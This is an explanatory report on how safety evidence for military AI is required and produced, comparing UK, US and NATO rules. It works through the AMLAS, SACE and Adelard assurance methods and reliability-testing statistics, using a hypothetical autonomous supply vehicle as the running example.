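In 2026 the Defence AI Centre, which gives the ministry technical guidance on AI, published an *AI Practitioner's Handbook* on how to meet JSP 936. According to Whittaker's law-firm summary, *AI and Defence*, the handbook contains templates for model cards and system cards, and a map of the recommended steps, the evidence each step needs and the people to consult when problems arise. System cards are the more useful addition because the NIST draft leaves them out. The handbook presents assurance as a cycle to repeat. Its part on law, ethics and governance was still in development when Whittaker wrote.

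The second part of JSP 936 contains the toolkit for rating ethical risk. The web page *Supporting Resources*, part of a discussion tool for developers made with Dstl, lists it as unavailable to the general public. Outsiders can therefore read about the duty to rate every use of AI, but not the method. A companion page, *The UK's AI Principles*, describes a primer of five questions whose answers go into an evidence log that grows as the project collects data.

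The latest public version of the first part of JSP 936 is version 1.1, from November 2024. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it in April 2026 under the entry *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. The ministry committed to reviewing the document at least every two years, so a review is due by November 2026.

### Hazards and risk acceptance in the United States

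A safety case begins with a claim, whereas MIL-STD-882E (2012), the main American safety standard for military systems, begins with hazards. Engineers list the ways a system could cause harm. They rate each hazard for severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and for probability, from frequent to improbable, and a matrix converts the two ratings into a high, serious, medium or low risk. They then try to reduce the risk, ideally by designing out the hazard and only as a last resort through warnings, procedures and training. They record this work in a hazard tracking system.

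An official must accept any remaining risk. The programme manager can accept a low or medium risk, but a serious risk goes to the programme executive officer and a high risk to the service's head of acquisition. A reviewer can therefore check that the right person accepted each risk.

The rating can depend heavily on guesses. Suppose the supply vehicle serves for 20 years, meets 20 people a day and misses 1 in 1,000, and that 1 miss in 100 is fatal. It would then kill someone about every 14 years. The standard would class that probability as "occasional", meaning likely to happen at some time in the vehicle's life, and it classes any death as catastrophic, so the risk is high. If only 1 miss in 1,000 is fatal, the interval grows to 137 years, the probability becomes "remote" and the risk falls to serious. A less senior official can then accept the risk, although the vehicle is the same and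 nobody has measured how often a miss is fatal.

The standard has separate rules for software, because engineers can rarely put a probability on its failures. It sets the amount of safety work according to the severity of the possible harm and how much control the software has. If the network alone decides whether the vehicle brakes for a person, it falls into the most demanding class. The engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. But they can learn very little about what a neural network will detect from the code that runs it.

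Under the American standard, when work in this class is incomplete, the engineers must record the software's contribution to the risk as high. The programme manager can then have the work done or ask a sufficiently senior person to formally accept the high risk. Britain's paragraph 206 forbids AI when the assurance risk is too great. The British rule is stricter as written, but the American one may be easier to audit because someone has to put their name to the decision.

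MIL-STD-882E binds a contractor when the contract cites it, much as 00-056 does. It can require the contractor to write a safety assessment report that summarises the hazards and the remaining risks. It does not require an argument that the list of hazards is complete or that the system is acceptably safe given the remaining risks. An individual contract may require an assurance case even though the standard does not.

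### Autonomous weapons

If the army mounted a gun on the vehicle that could select and fire at targets without further human action, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, would also apply. The department first issued the directive in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and revised it in January 2023. Developers must put such weapons through rigorous verification and validation and realistic tests, including tests against opponents who adapt. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

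Under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, senior officials review an autonomous weapon before formal development starts and again before fielding, unless an exception applies. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive's 2023 revision added a full-page flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to oversee the process, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits. Reviewers ask some of the questions that a safety case answers, but the directive does not require developers to answer them in one structured argument.

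According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the 2023 text within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in July. The 2023 text applies until the department replaces it.

### Operational testing

Developmental tests check whether a system meets its specification. In operational tests, ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions. American federal law requires an initial operational test before a major weapons programme goes beyond low-rate production, and largely bars the contractor's staff from taking part. An independent director reports the results to the defence secretary and to Congress. Britain's JSP 936 has no equivalent requirement that evidence about an individual system come from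 someone other than its builder and go to a reader outside the ministry. The American requirement covers major programmes, however, and an AI model delivered as a software update may not count as one.

Autonomous systems may soon be assessed differently. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up Project Agincourt, which is to lead to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes one joint task force as responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. If that arrangement holds, the people who judge whether a system is ready will work for the organisation that wants to deploy it. A Senate bill would also give a new robotics command authority over operational tests, but the House had not agreed to it.

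The project's leaders wrote in October that "evidence will decide outcomes", in a letter reported in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. By evidence they meant results from competitions, exercises and combat, and they gave no date for starting operational testing. Such evidence is realistic and hard to fake, but it mostly shows whether a system does its job. A drone can win a competition without anyone recording how close it flew to spectators, and combat results arrive only after people near the system have been put at risk.

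### The 30-day target and the waiver board

Agincourt builds on a strategy that the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's new name, adopted on 9 January. The strategy was one of three memoranda that day. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes them as together setting out an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed. The strategy aims to put new AI models into use within 30 days of their public release. It chiefly concerns general-purpose models like those on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for its 3 million personnel, but the same deadline would leave little time to test the supply vehicle. At 100 staged encounters a day, the test of 2,000 would take 20 working days, or four weeks. The team would have two days left to agree the pass criteria, check the results and write the report.

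The strategy also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth makes clear that this includes testing by listing test and evaluation among the barriers that the department now treats as "operational risks". He also describes what appears to be the same body as a "SWAT team" that can take obstacles up to the deputy secretary.

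The board cannot set aside an act of Congress, so it cannot waive the operational test of a major programme. MIL-STD-882E, Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's own test instructions are not statutes, and on the face of it the board could waive any of them for an AI project. There is a reasonable case for some such power, because some requirements are out of date and delay can also lead to deaths if soldiers have to drive the supply runs themselves. How the board records its waivers matters a great deal for the evidence, because a reviewer who finds no night test needs to know whether the team forgot it, hid it or had permission to skip it.

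Congress could take some requirements out of the board's control by making them law. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a pending bill introduced by Senators Coons and Reed, would add requirements for the review and verification of autonomous weapons and military AI to the part of federal law that governs the armed forces.

One American change adds requirements. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction in force since 8 September 2026 for teams that use AI to write software. They must treat AI-generated code as unverified, have a human approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and record the models, versions and significant datasets used to generate or test the software. That record goes into an evidence package meant to make the AI-driven parts traceable. The record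 would cover an AI tool that helped to write the vehicle's brake controller. But the instruction is about how teams write software, and does not require evidence of how well the vehicle's own network detects people.

### NATO

NATO has no finished certificate that could replace national evidence. In early 2023 its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI, which the alliance expected to finish by the end of that year. In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence still described the standard as under development, and called the wider question of how allies' ethical and technical requirements would fit together "a live discussion". In the meantime, the responsible British officer must be satisfied that an ally's AI meets British policy, and must have a statement of ethics assurance, before using it.

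### The rules compared

| Rule | Evidence demanded | From whom | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSP 936, annual statement (UK) | Statement of AI ethical assurance, with auditable evidence behind it | Boards of the ministry's organisations | Second Permanent Under Secretary; the public gets a summary |
| JSP 936, system requirements (UK) | Performance targets, tests across the design domain, data provenance | Project teams, and suppliers through contracts | Risk owners, and senior approvers for higher-risk projects |
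| Defence Standards 00-056 and 00-055 (UK) | A safety case, with evidence for its software | Suppliers whose contracts cite them | The ministry |
| Aviation regulator's notice (UK, guidance) | A safety case that includes AI risks and the uncertainty about them | Applicants for approval | Military Aviation Authority |
| MIL-STD-882E (US) | Hazard records and acceptance of each remaining risk; no assurance case | Contractors and programme offices | Officials who accept the risks |
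| Directive 3000.09 (US) | Verification, validation and realistic tests; no assurance case | Developers of autonomous weapons | Senior Pentagon reviewers |
| Operational test law (US) | A realistic test before full production | Major weapons programmes | Defence secretary and Congress |
| Certification standard (NATO) | Not settled; under development in November 2024 | Not settled | Not settled |

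## How is safety evidence for a military AI system produced?

None of these rules sets out how a team should produce evidence about a neural network. For that, the Military Aviation Authority points applicants to outside guidance, including the University of York's AMLAS method. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages that run alongside development. At each stage the team does some engineering, records it, and uses the records to fill in an argument template. Together, the completed templates form a safety case for the learned component.

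| Stage | What the team does | Main records | Claim they support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which of the system's safety requirements the network has to meet | Safety requirements allocated to the network | The network meets these requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | Turns them into measurable targets | Targets, and the results of checking them | The targets capture what the allocated requirements intended |
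| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks the data | Data requirements, three data sets, a log of how the team made them, check results | The data is good enough to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models and chooses one | The model, a development log, internal test results | The team developed the model in a suitable way |
| 5. Verification | Has independent people test the model or prove properties of it | Verification results and log | The model meets each target on inputs it has not seen |
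| 6. Deployment | Installs the model and tests the whole system | A log of expected errors, integration test results | The system meets its requirements with the model installed, and goes on doing so in use |

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*) applied all six stages of the method to SMIRK, a civilian emergency braking system for cars that runs only in a simulator. They published the whole safety case, which has 34 artefacts. Like the supply vehicle, SMIRK brakes when it detects people ahead.

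### From a hazard to a test

The supply vehicle's main hazard is that it fails to stop for a person. A team following AMLAS might trace this hazard to a test as follows:

- Hazard: the vehicle fails to stop for a person in its path.
- Requirement on the detector: it reports any person in the path before the vehicle is within 15 metres of them.
- Measurable targets: the network misses a person in at most 4% of single camera frames and at most 1 in 1,000 encounters, by day and night, whatever the person's posture or clothing.
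- Data requirement: the images show people standing, crouching and lying down, 10 to 40 metres away, in camouflage and in ordinary clothes, in dry weather and rain, by daylight and by headlamp.
- Test: on a wet night, the vehicle drives at 30 km/h towards a crouching dummy in camouflage, and passes if the network reports the dummy before the 15-metre mark.

The 15 metres is the vehicle's stopping distance plus a margin. Suppose the vehicle drives at 30 km/h, takes half a second to apply its brakes after a report, and then slows by 5 metres per second every second. It travels about 4 metres before the brakes engage and 7 metres while braking, and the team adds a 4-metre margin. The team sets this requirement in the scoping stage. It doesn't specify a metric or type of network, because Hawkins and colleagues want it to hold whatever technology the team later uses.

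The second stage needs targets for performance, meaning how often the model is right, and for robustness, meaning how well it copes with inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. The York guidance gives 93% accuracy at spotting people as an example of a performance target. Borg and colleagues adopted that figure for SMIRK, along with a limit of 7% on missed people within 50 metres. They checked that 93% was workable in the simulator, but this doesn't show that it is safe, so the army should derive its own figure from the risk it has agreed to accept.

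Claim 2 allows one miss in 1,000 encounters. Suppose the vehicle brakes when the network reports a person in at least three of the last five frames. If the network missed people in 7% of frames, and its misses in successive frames were independent, it would miss about 1 person in 325. At 4% it would miss about 1 in 1,700, which is within the limit. But successive frames look alike, so misses are not independent and the real miss rate would be higher. The team therefore also needs a target for whole encounters that it tests directly. SMIRK has a similar target for runs of frames. In 99% of five-frame sequences, the network must detect the person in at least four frames.

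Someone also has to check that the targets capture the original intent, usually through expert review or simulation. When Borg and colleagues formally inspected their requirements, they found that two were missing, on people's size and appearance. They deliberately designed SMIRK to detect only upright people, not people sitting or lying on the road. On an army base, the same limit would exclude a soldier lying down to look under a truck.

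A reviewer can follow such a chain from the hazard to the wet-night test or in reverse. SMIRK's developers made this easier by publishing a matrix that shows which data requirements support each target. An empty row means either that nobody collected data for that target or that the target, like one on processing speed, doesn't depend on the data.

### Data that fits the requirement

Data requirements under AMLAS cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For the supply vehicle, relevant images are taken from the height of its camera, and a balanced set isn't mostly daylight images. Accuracy largely means correct labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which a model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists resolved their disagreements about the labels instead of taking a majority vote.

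Completeness is the hardest of the four to achieve. Three postures, four kinds of clothing, five kinds of weather, four light levels and six distances make 1,440 combinations, so the team's 2,000 staged encounters would average fewer than two for each. The number of encounters needed to support a given miss rate is a separate, statistical question. The York team accepts that most practical systems can't cover every combination. It wants developers to search systematically for the gaps and explain why each one is tolerable.

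Borg and colleagues used a common shortcut, reducing 2,430 combinations to 25 test scenarios in which every pair of conditions occurs at least once. These scenarios may miss a failure that requires three conditions together, such as a crouching soldier on a wet night.

JSP 936 requires a team to keep training and verification data separate. AMLAS also hides the verification data from the developers, because developers who see an image that the network got wrong can train it to handle that image without fixing the wider weakness. The people who collect verification data try to find realistic ways to make the network fail. They might look for combinations of fog, ice and glare that would be rare in a data set of normal driving.

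SMIRK's developers used different human figures in each data set. They used three of the simulator's eight figures for development, two for internal tests, and the last three, including the only child, for verification. The army could likewise use different soldiers in each data set.

Borg and colleagues found that the limits of simulated data particularly weakened their examples of things that are not people, which were plain shapes such as cones and spheres. The supply vehicle will meet more varied objects, such as dogs, tarpaulins and stacked crates.

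### Training and verifying the network

At the learning stage, the team trains several candidate models, chooses one and logs its reasons. SMIRK's developers also logged their choice of how confident the network must be before it reports a person. With a lower threshold, the network finds more people but raises more false alarms. The developers chose 0.448, which kept false detections on their development data to their limit of 0.1 per 100 images.

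On the internal test data, about 139,500 images, the model missed people within 50 metres in about 0.3% of images, far below the 7% limit. But it exceeded the limit on false detections, with 0.42 per 100 images within 80 metres, because it mistook cones and spheres for people. The developers had planned for this with an anomaly detector, a second network that rejects images unlike the training data. Adding it cut false detections to 0.012 per 100 images, but it also rejected some real people, so the number of images with a missed person within 50 metres rose from 173 to 193. Publishing the failure makes this good evidence, because readers can see both the problem and the drawback of the fix.

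These limits would be wrong for the supply vehicle, even though its task is very similar. SMIRK's developers tolerated many more misses than false alarms because a driver can still brake if the system misses someone, but can do nothing about a sudden stop for no reason. The supply vehicle has no driver, and at low speed on a base an unnecessary stop is mostly a nuisance, while a miss may kill someone. Its limits should therefore tolerate more false alarms than misses, the reverse of SMIRK's.

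Different people then lead verification, which repeats the tests on the hidden data. For SMIRK, engineers from another company in the same research project led this work and took no part in building the model, so they were independent of the developers but not of the project. Hawkins and colleagues want more independence for models that could do more harm, so an army might reasonably bring in a test organisation with no stake in the vehicle.

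Engineers can also prove some properties of a network mathematically. For example, the York guidance cites a proof that a neural network for drone collision avoidance gives no inconsistent alerts within the regions checked. Proofs are less useful for networks that process camera images. Engineers may be able to prove that a network's answer for one image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 0.06, but this gives the army very little evidence of how the network will perform in rain.

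### Installing it in the vehicle

A network that passes its own tests can still fail in the vehicle, for instance if the vehicle's computer runs it too slowly. At the deployment stage, the team lists the errors it expects and shows that the vehicle can tolerate them. The York guidance gives the example of a person who walks behind an obstacle and disappears from the detector's output for a few frames. The person is still there, so the vehicle should keep treating them as present for a moment.

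The team must also monitor whether its assumptions hold. If it verified the network only down to a certain light level, the vehicle needs a light sensor and a rule for what to do when the light falls below that level.

Tests of the whole vehicle can also correct the component's score. In SMIRK's tests, a detection counted as false if the network's box around a person was much too small or too large, even though there was a person in the road and braking would have been right.

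One useful way to gather evidence is shadow running, in which the new system runs in real conditions while another system or a person stays in control. For the supply vehicle, a soldier could drive the usual routes for some months while the network processed the camera images without controlling the brakes. Each time the driver braked for someone the network did not report, the team would have found a possible miss, using a braking record that is independent of the network.

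The weakest part of an AMLAS case is likely to be the claim that the vehicle will keep meeting its requirements in service. Hawkins and colleagues give design advice on this claim but leave the evidence from operation to other guidance.

### What the network's own case leaves out

An AMLAS safety argument explicitly assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct. Even a flawless AMLAS case would therefore omit the risk of a vehicle reversing into someone if nobody had thought of it.

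York's second method, SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), supplies those requirements. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes it as an iterative, eight-stage method for systems that make decisions without direct human control in complex but known settings. SACE starts from the whole system in its surroundings. The paper adapts the same principles to trains that exist only as a concept, on the reasoning that a developer should find out whether a system is feasible before spending much on it.

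On the base, this wider analysis would reveal hazards that no detector can remove. Suppose someone steps out from behind a parked lorry 5 metres ahead. At 30 km/h the vehicle needs 11 metres to stop, so it will hit them even if the network detects them instantly. At 18 km/h it can stop in 5 metres. The case therefore needs a speed limit near parked vehicles or a ban on parking along the route. The word "known" also limits what the army can conclude. It can survey the roads of its own base, but a case made there wouldn't apply to a supply route near the front.

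Habli and colleagues fit both methods into what they call the BIG argument, for Balanced, Integrated and Grounded. It has four parts:

- An ethics argument weighs safety against other values such as privacy. The roadside cameras that could give the supply vehicle a second record of its misses would also film staff all day, and here the army would have to justify that.
- A system argument, based on SACE, covers hazards and the controls on them, including backup components, monitoring and human oversight.
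- A model argument, based on AMLAS, covers a model trained for one purpose.
- A separate argument covers general-purpose models, such as large language models, with evidence from evaluations, audits and attacks by testers.

The last part is necessary because AMLAS is mainly for traditional components, such as image classifiers, and not for generative AI, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) state in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. If soldiers gave the vehicle its orders through a language model, AMLAS would cover the vehicle's image recognition but not how the language model interprets the orders.

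### A conventional monitor around the network

Adelard, a London safety consultancy, wrote a set of argument templates for Dstl that deal more directly with a network nobody can fully verify. The templates by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) cover requirements, hazard analysis, a learned sensor, a safety monitor and later changes to the system. The team chose templates that supply a structure and leave the difficult thinking to the user, rather than the kind that works like a legal form for a will, where the user only fills in the details.

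Their arguments use Claims-Arguments-Evidence with an added side claim, which justifies the step from the lower claims to the one above. For the supply vehicle, claim 1 rests on detecting people and braking for them, and the side claim would be that the vehicle has no other way of hitting someone. Stating the side claim explicitly prompts reviewers to look for exceptions, such as the person behind the lorry.

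The templates support the learned sensor with real and simulated trials and with evidence about how the team developed it. The monitor template adds environmental, health and behaviour guards around the learned component, along with recovery actions. On the supply vehicle, an environmental guard could stop the vehicle when snow begins to fall, and a health guard could stop it when the camera no longer sends usable images. The behaviour guard could be the emergency braking radar.

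With that radar, the case can also claim that the vehicle brakes whenever the radar detects an object within stopping distance, regardless of the network's output. Engineers can support this claim with radar trials, a review of the radar's short program, and perhaps a proof. Similarly, *ACCESS* (2024) includes formal verification of the safety controller in an assurance case for an autonomous underwater vehicle.

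Multiplying the network's and the radar's failure rates gives the rate at which both fail only if their failures are unrelated. Suppose the network misses 1 person in 1,000 and the radar 1 in 100. Multiplying suggests that both would miss the same person once in 100,000 encounters. But if half of the people the network misses are lying flat on the road, and the radar misses half of those people too, the combined rate is about 1 in 3,900, some 25 times worse. The team therefore has to test the two together on the hard cases. Bloomfield and colleagues list separate evidence for the sensor alone, the sensor within its guards, and the whole system.

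A monitor that uses the same camera as the network is weaker still, because mud on the lens blinds both at once. SMIRK's anomaly detector examines the same camera image as its pedestrian detector. It also has the opposite effect to the supply vehicle's radar, because it can prevent braking. SMIRK brakes only if its radar detects an object, the network recognises a person, and neither the anomaly detector nor a set of simple rules rejects the detection.

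Once the anomaly detector rejects an object, the object stays rejected, whatever later frames show. The developers call this arrangement a safety cage. It protects against braking for no reason but doesn't protect a person whom the network has missed.

A monitor also needs a safe state to fall back on. Stopping is usually safe on a base, but a vehicle that stops under fire may endanger the soldiers waiting for its supplies. A reviewer also can't judge the network's performance from the claim about the radar. If the network performs poorly and the vehicle relies mostly on the radar, it may brake for bushes so often that somebody switches the radar off.

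### Testing against attack

SMIRK's safety case leaves out deliberate attacks because the car-industry standard behind it excludes them, but a military case can't leave them out. A miss rate measured in ordinary encounters is also a poor guide to how often the system would miss an enemy. The network might fail to detect people wearing an unusual clothing pattern that ordinary staff never wear, but an enemy who discovers the pattern can use it every time.

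The guidance from Hawkins and colleagues does tell a team to record the erroneous inputs that an adversary might cause, but gives no results from attack tests. For the supply vehicle, a team of testers playing the attacker could try at least these:

- clothing or painted patterns that hide a person from the network
- bright light aimed at the camera, or interference with the radar
- false images of people that make the vehicle stop where an ambush is waiting
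- mislabelled pictures slipped into the training data

Software can help find inputs that a neural network gets wrong. Borg and colleagues describe one tool, DeepXplore, that keeps altering an input until similar driving networks disagree about it, which suggests that at least one of them is wrong.

The record of an attack test should state how much the testers knew and how long they had, because a failure to break the system means little if they had one afternoon and no access to the network. A more useful claim would be, for example, that four testers with a copy of the network and two weeks found no clothing that hid a person in daylight within 40 metres, though even this covers only what they tried. The developers should not see all the successful attacks, for the same reason that they should not see the verification images. If the testers keep some back, they can find out whether a repair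 fixed the weakness itself or only the attacks the developers saw.

### Supervisors who have to notice

A safety case may also rely on a person to step in. Hawkins and colleagues accept that a team can require less of the network if a human oversees it, provided the team allows for problems such as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. SMIRK's hazard analysis rates a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can brake. The army might want to rate this hazard the same way for the supply vehicle, because a supervisor watches its camera feed from a control room and has a stop button.

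A supervisor has very little time to step in if the vehicle fails to brake. A working vehicle starts to brake no later than 15 metres from a person, and it needs 11 metres to stop. A supervisor who waits to see whether it brakes therefore has to press the button within the next 4 metres, which the vehicle covers in less than half a second at 30 km/h. Any delay on the radio link shortens that time further, so the supervisor would have to press the button before knowing whether the vehicle had failed. Showing the network's detections on the screen would help, because a person without a box around them would be a warning before the braking point.

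Only a trial can show whether supervisors manage this. It should test the soldiers who will do the job, for a whole shift, with as many vehicles to watch as they would have in service. The team would stage misses without warning and record when each person became visible, when the supervisor pressed the button and where the vehicle stopped. They would also record unnecessary stops, since a supervisor who stops the vehicle all the time would catch every miss.

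Supervisors will probably perform better in such a trial than in service, where each would see a miss only about every 50 days. A trial that staged misses at that rate would take years, so the team has to stage them far more often, and supervisors who have just seen a miss are likely to be more alert than those who have seen none for weeks. Habli and colleagues add that oversight suffers when people don't feel safe to disagree with an AI system. A private may hesitate to halt a convoy that a senior officer is waiting for, and a trial in which nobody is waiting won't show that hesitation.

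### Use in defence so far

No defence organisation appears to have published a safety case built with AMLAS, SACE or the Adelard templates together with its test results. The University of York gives three worked examples of AMLAS: SMIRK, a satellite system that detects wildfires, and a system that advises doctors on treating sepsis. Paterson and colleagues report uses in healthcare, the car industry and aerospace, but for defence they claim only that AMLAS has supported policy and guidance.

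Dstl commissioned a study to create a safety argument structure for all types of autonomous systems, and McCloskey, Allsopp and Carter (2019) presented it at a naval technology conference. The Adelard team took its templates to two workshops with staff from the Ministry of Defence and Dstl and with experts from the United States and Germany.

The closest thing to a military application is a talk listed by the UDT conference, *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (2026). A product safety engineer from Thales UK was to describe how to align naval camera systems that use machine learning with AMLAS, with stricter assurance as people move from approving each action to supervising the system. The conference programme lists the topics but no results.

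Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, judge that AMLAS does not yet suit systems that need the highest levels of assurance, such as autonomous ships. They would keep the hazard analysis and Safety Integrity Levels of IEC 61508 and change only the later steps, following a 2024 technical report, IEC TR 5469. That report sorts AI by how much control it has and by how far existing standards can assure it. The supply vehicle's network would fall into the group with the most control, because its output can apply the brakes without a human decision. It would probably also fall into a class that existing standards alone cannot cover.

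Like Adler and Klaes, Barker and colleagues still want a safety case at the end, and they offer their method as a way to produce the AI evidence for it. Their example, a collision-avoidance system for ships, is illustrative. The published results so far come from civilian systems, and those for SMIRK come from simulations of clear daytime weather on an otherwise empty country road with at most one pedestrian. Secrecy may partly explain the lack of published military results, and complete military cases may exist that outsiders cannot read.

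## How much testing would support a reliability claim?

A risk owner must decide if there are enough test results, whether or not the army publishes them. A short calculation gives the minimum number of test encounters needed to support claim 2, that the supply vehicle misses at most 1 person in 1,000 encounters. The calculation assumes that every encounter has the same chance of a miss, that encounters do not affect one another, and that the test encounters resemble those in service.

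Suppose the vehicle's true miss rate is p. It detects the person in one encounter with probability 1 − p, and in n encounters in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The team wants a test that a vehicle on the wrong side of the limit would very probably fail. If it accepts a 5% risk of passing such a vehicle, its confidence C is 95%, and it needs enough encounters to bring (1 − p)ⁿ down to 1 − C. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

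n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.001 and C = 0.95, the team needs 2,995 encounters without a miss. For small p and 95% confidence, the number needed is about 3/p, so a claim with p ten times smaller takes about ten times as many encounters.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that the 95% means a clean test would have at most a 5% chance of happening if the failure rate were above the limit. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the vehicle meets the limit, which would also depend on how good the vehicle was likely to be before testing.

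The team needs more encounters if there are misses, about 4,740 with one miss and about 6,300 with two. The test described earlier, with one miss in 2,000, therefore supports a miss rate of only about 1 in 420. A vehicle with a miss rate exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000 would do at least that well about 41% of the time.

The team also can't plan a clean run of 2,995, see one miss, and then extend the test to 4,740 as if that had been the plan. A vehicle at the limit would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it has two chances. A reviewer can detect this only if the team registered its stopping rule before testing.

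Good vehicles can also fail a test that allows no misses. A vehicle that misses 1 person in 2,000 is twice as good as the claim requires, but it would complete 2,995 encounters without a miss only 22% of the time. One that misses 1 in 10,000 would do so 74% of the time. The developers therefore need a vehicle far better than the claim to be fairly sure of passing. At 100 staged encounters a day, the test takes 30 working days, or six weeks, which already exceeds the Pentagon's 30-day target for fielding new models.

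### Very low failure rates

Some components work continuously, so engineers state their failure rates per hour. Suppose the army wanted to claim that the vehicle's brake controller fails dangerously at most once in a million hours. By the same reasoning, it would need about 3 million failure-free hours of testing. That would take 342 years with one controller running day and night, or about three and a half years with 100 of them.

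Aircraft software has to be far more reliable than that. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a requirement that a system have a one-in-a-billion probability of failing on a 10-hour mission. The expected testing time to see one failure would be 10 billion hours, which would take 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

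Butler and Finelli also examined three apparent ways around this problem. The first is to find and fix bugs, then extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Using data from a real program, they projected that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before it was good enough, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. The calculated failure rate is tiny, but the calculation assumes that the versions fail independently. In an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs, they failed together far more often than independence predicts. (Multiplying the miss rates of the vehicle's camera network and its emergency radar would be the same mistake.) The third is to test faster than real time, which helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. A flight controller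 handles ten or more inputs every second, but the supply vehicle meets 20 people a day and testers can stage 100 encounters a day, so the army can use this method for claim 2.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who worked on software reliability in London, reached the same conclusion in the same year. If all anyone knows about a system is that it has run for some period without failing, it has about an even chance of running for as long again. So after 2,995 encounters without a miss, the vehicle has about an even chance of missing at least once in the next 2,995, which would take 150 days.

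Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either lower the requirement or stop trying to demonstrate it by experiment. Ashmore (2014), a scientist at the British defence laboratory Dstl, was more hopeful about ordinary requirements. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, he argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He expected standards to leave such numbers out because of that limit, and warned that a team that merely follows a standard may then miss a chance to reduce the risk.

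### Encounters that are not independent

Successive camera frames look alike, so 30 frames from one approach provide much less evidence than 30 separate trials. A team short of encounters would therefore overstate its evidence if it counted each frame as a trial. Suppose it films 100 approaches of 30 frames each and the network finds the person in all 3,000 frames. Counted that way, the frames would be just enough under the formula to claim a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 frames.

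Survey statisticians usually correct for clustered samples by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each cluster and ρ is the correlation between two members of the same cluster. With 30 frames per encounter and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 15.5, so the 3,000 frames count as roughly 194 trials. 194 trials without a miss support only a claim that the miss rate is below about 1.5%, or 1 in 65. Even this figure is rough, because the team can't estimate the correlation between misses from a test that had none. Claim 2 is about encounters, and the test had only 100 of them, enough to support a rate below about 1 in 34.

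Counting encounters instead of frames only partly solves the problem, because the same six soldiers may cross the same road all afternoon. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, analyzed how doubt about whether tests are independent affects a reviewer's confidence. Their model has two unknowns, the overall failure rate and the probability that a failure is followed by another. If the second is higher, failures come in bursts, as they might when a vehicle drives into conditions it handles badly.

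They found that if a reviewer has any suspicion of such links, a long enough run of successes can lower confidence in the system. Suppose a reviewer believes that the vehicle probably misses 1 person in 10,000. A vehicle with that miss rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 encounters without a miss. If it does, the reviewer has to consider other explanations, such as that the staged encounters were too easy or that the team's scoring method overlooks misses. More encounters of the same kind without a miss would make those explanations more plausible.

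There are two exceptions. If the software may be faultless, the reviewer would expect a perfect record, and confidence levels off instead of falling. By Salako and Zhao's formula, if a reviewer starts out thinking there is a 70% chance that a program is faultless and a 10% chance that its test results are linked, their confidence can never exceed about 87.5%. This exception could apply to the emergency radar's short program, but nobody expects a neural network to be faultless. The second exception is a test that produces a few isolated misses. These show that the test can produce misses, so confidence can eventually climb towards certainty, although each one greatly increases the amount of testing needed.

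### Covering the operating domain

The formula supports a reliability claim only for the mix of conditions in the test. Software engineers call the mix a system meets in service its operational profile, and test cases should occur with the same probabilities as they do in service. If a third of the people on the base's roads are there after dark, a third of the test encounters should happen after dark.

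Even a test with the right mix of encounters can miss a dangerous failure. Suppose the network never detects a soldier who is crouching in camouflage on a wet night, and that 1 encounter in 2,000 is of this kind. A random sample of 2,995 encounters has a 22% chance of containing none of them. The vehicle could then pass the test, and claim 2 could still be true, since 1 in 2,000 is within the limit. But the vehicle would miss such a soldier about every 100 days, and soldiers who often work in those conditions would face a much higher risk than the average.

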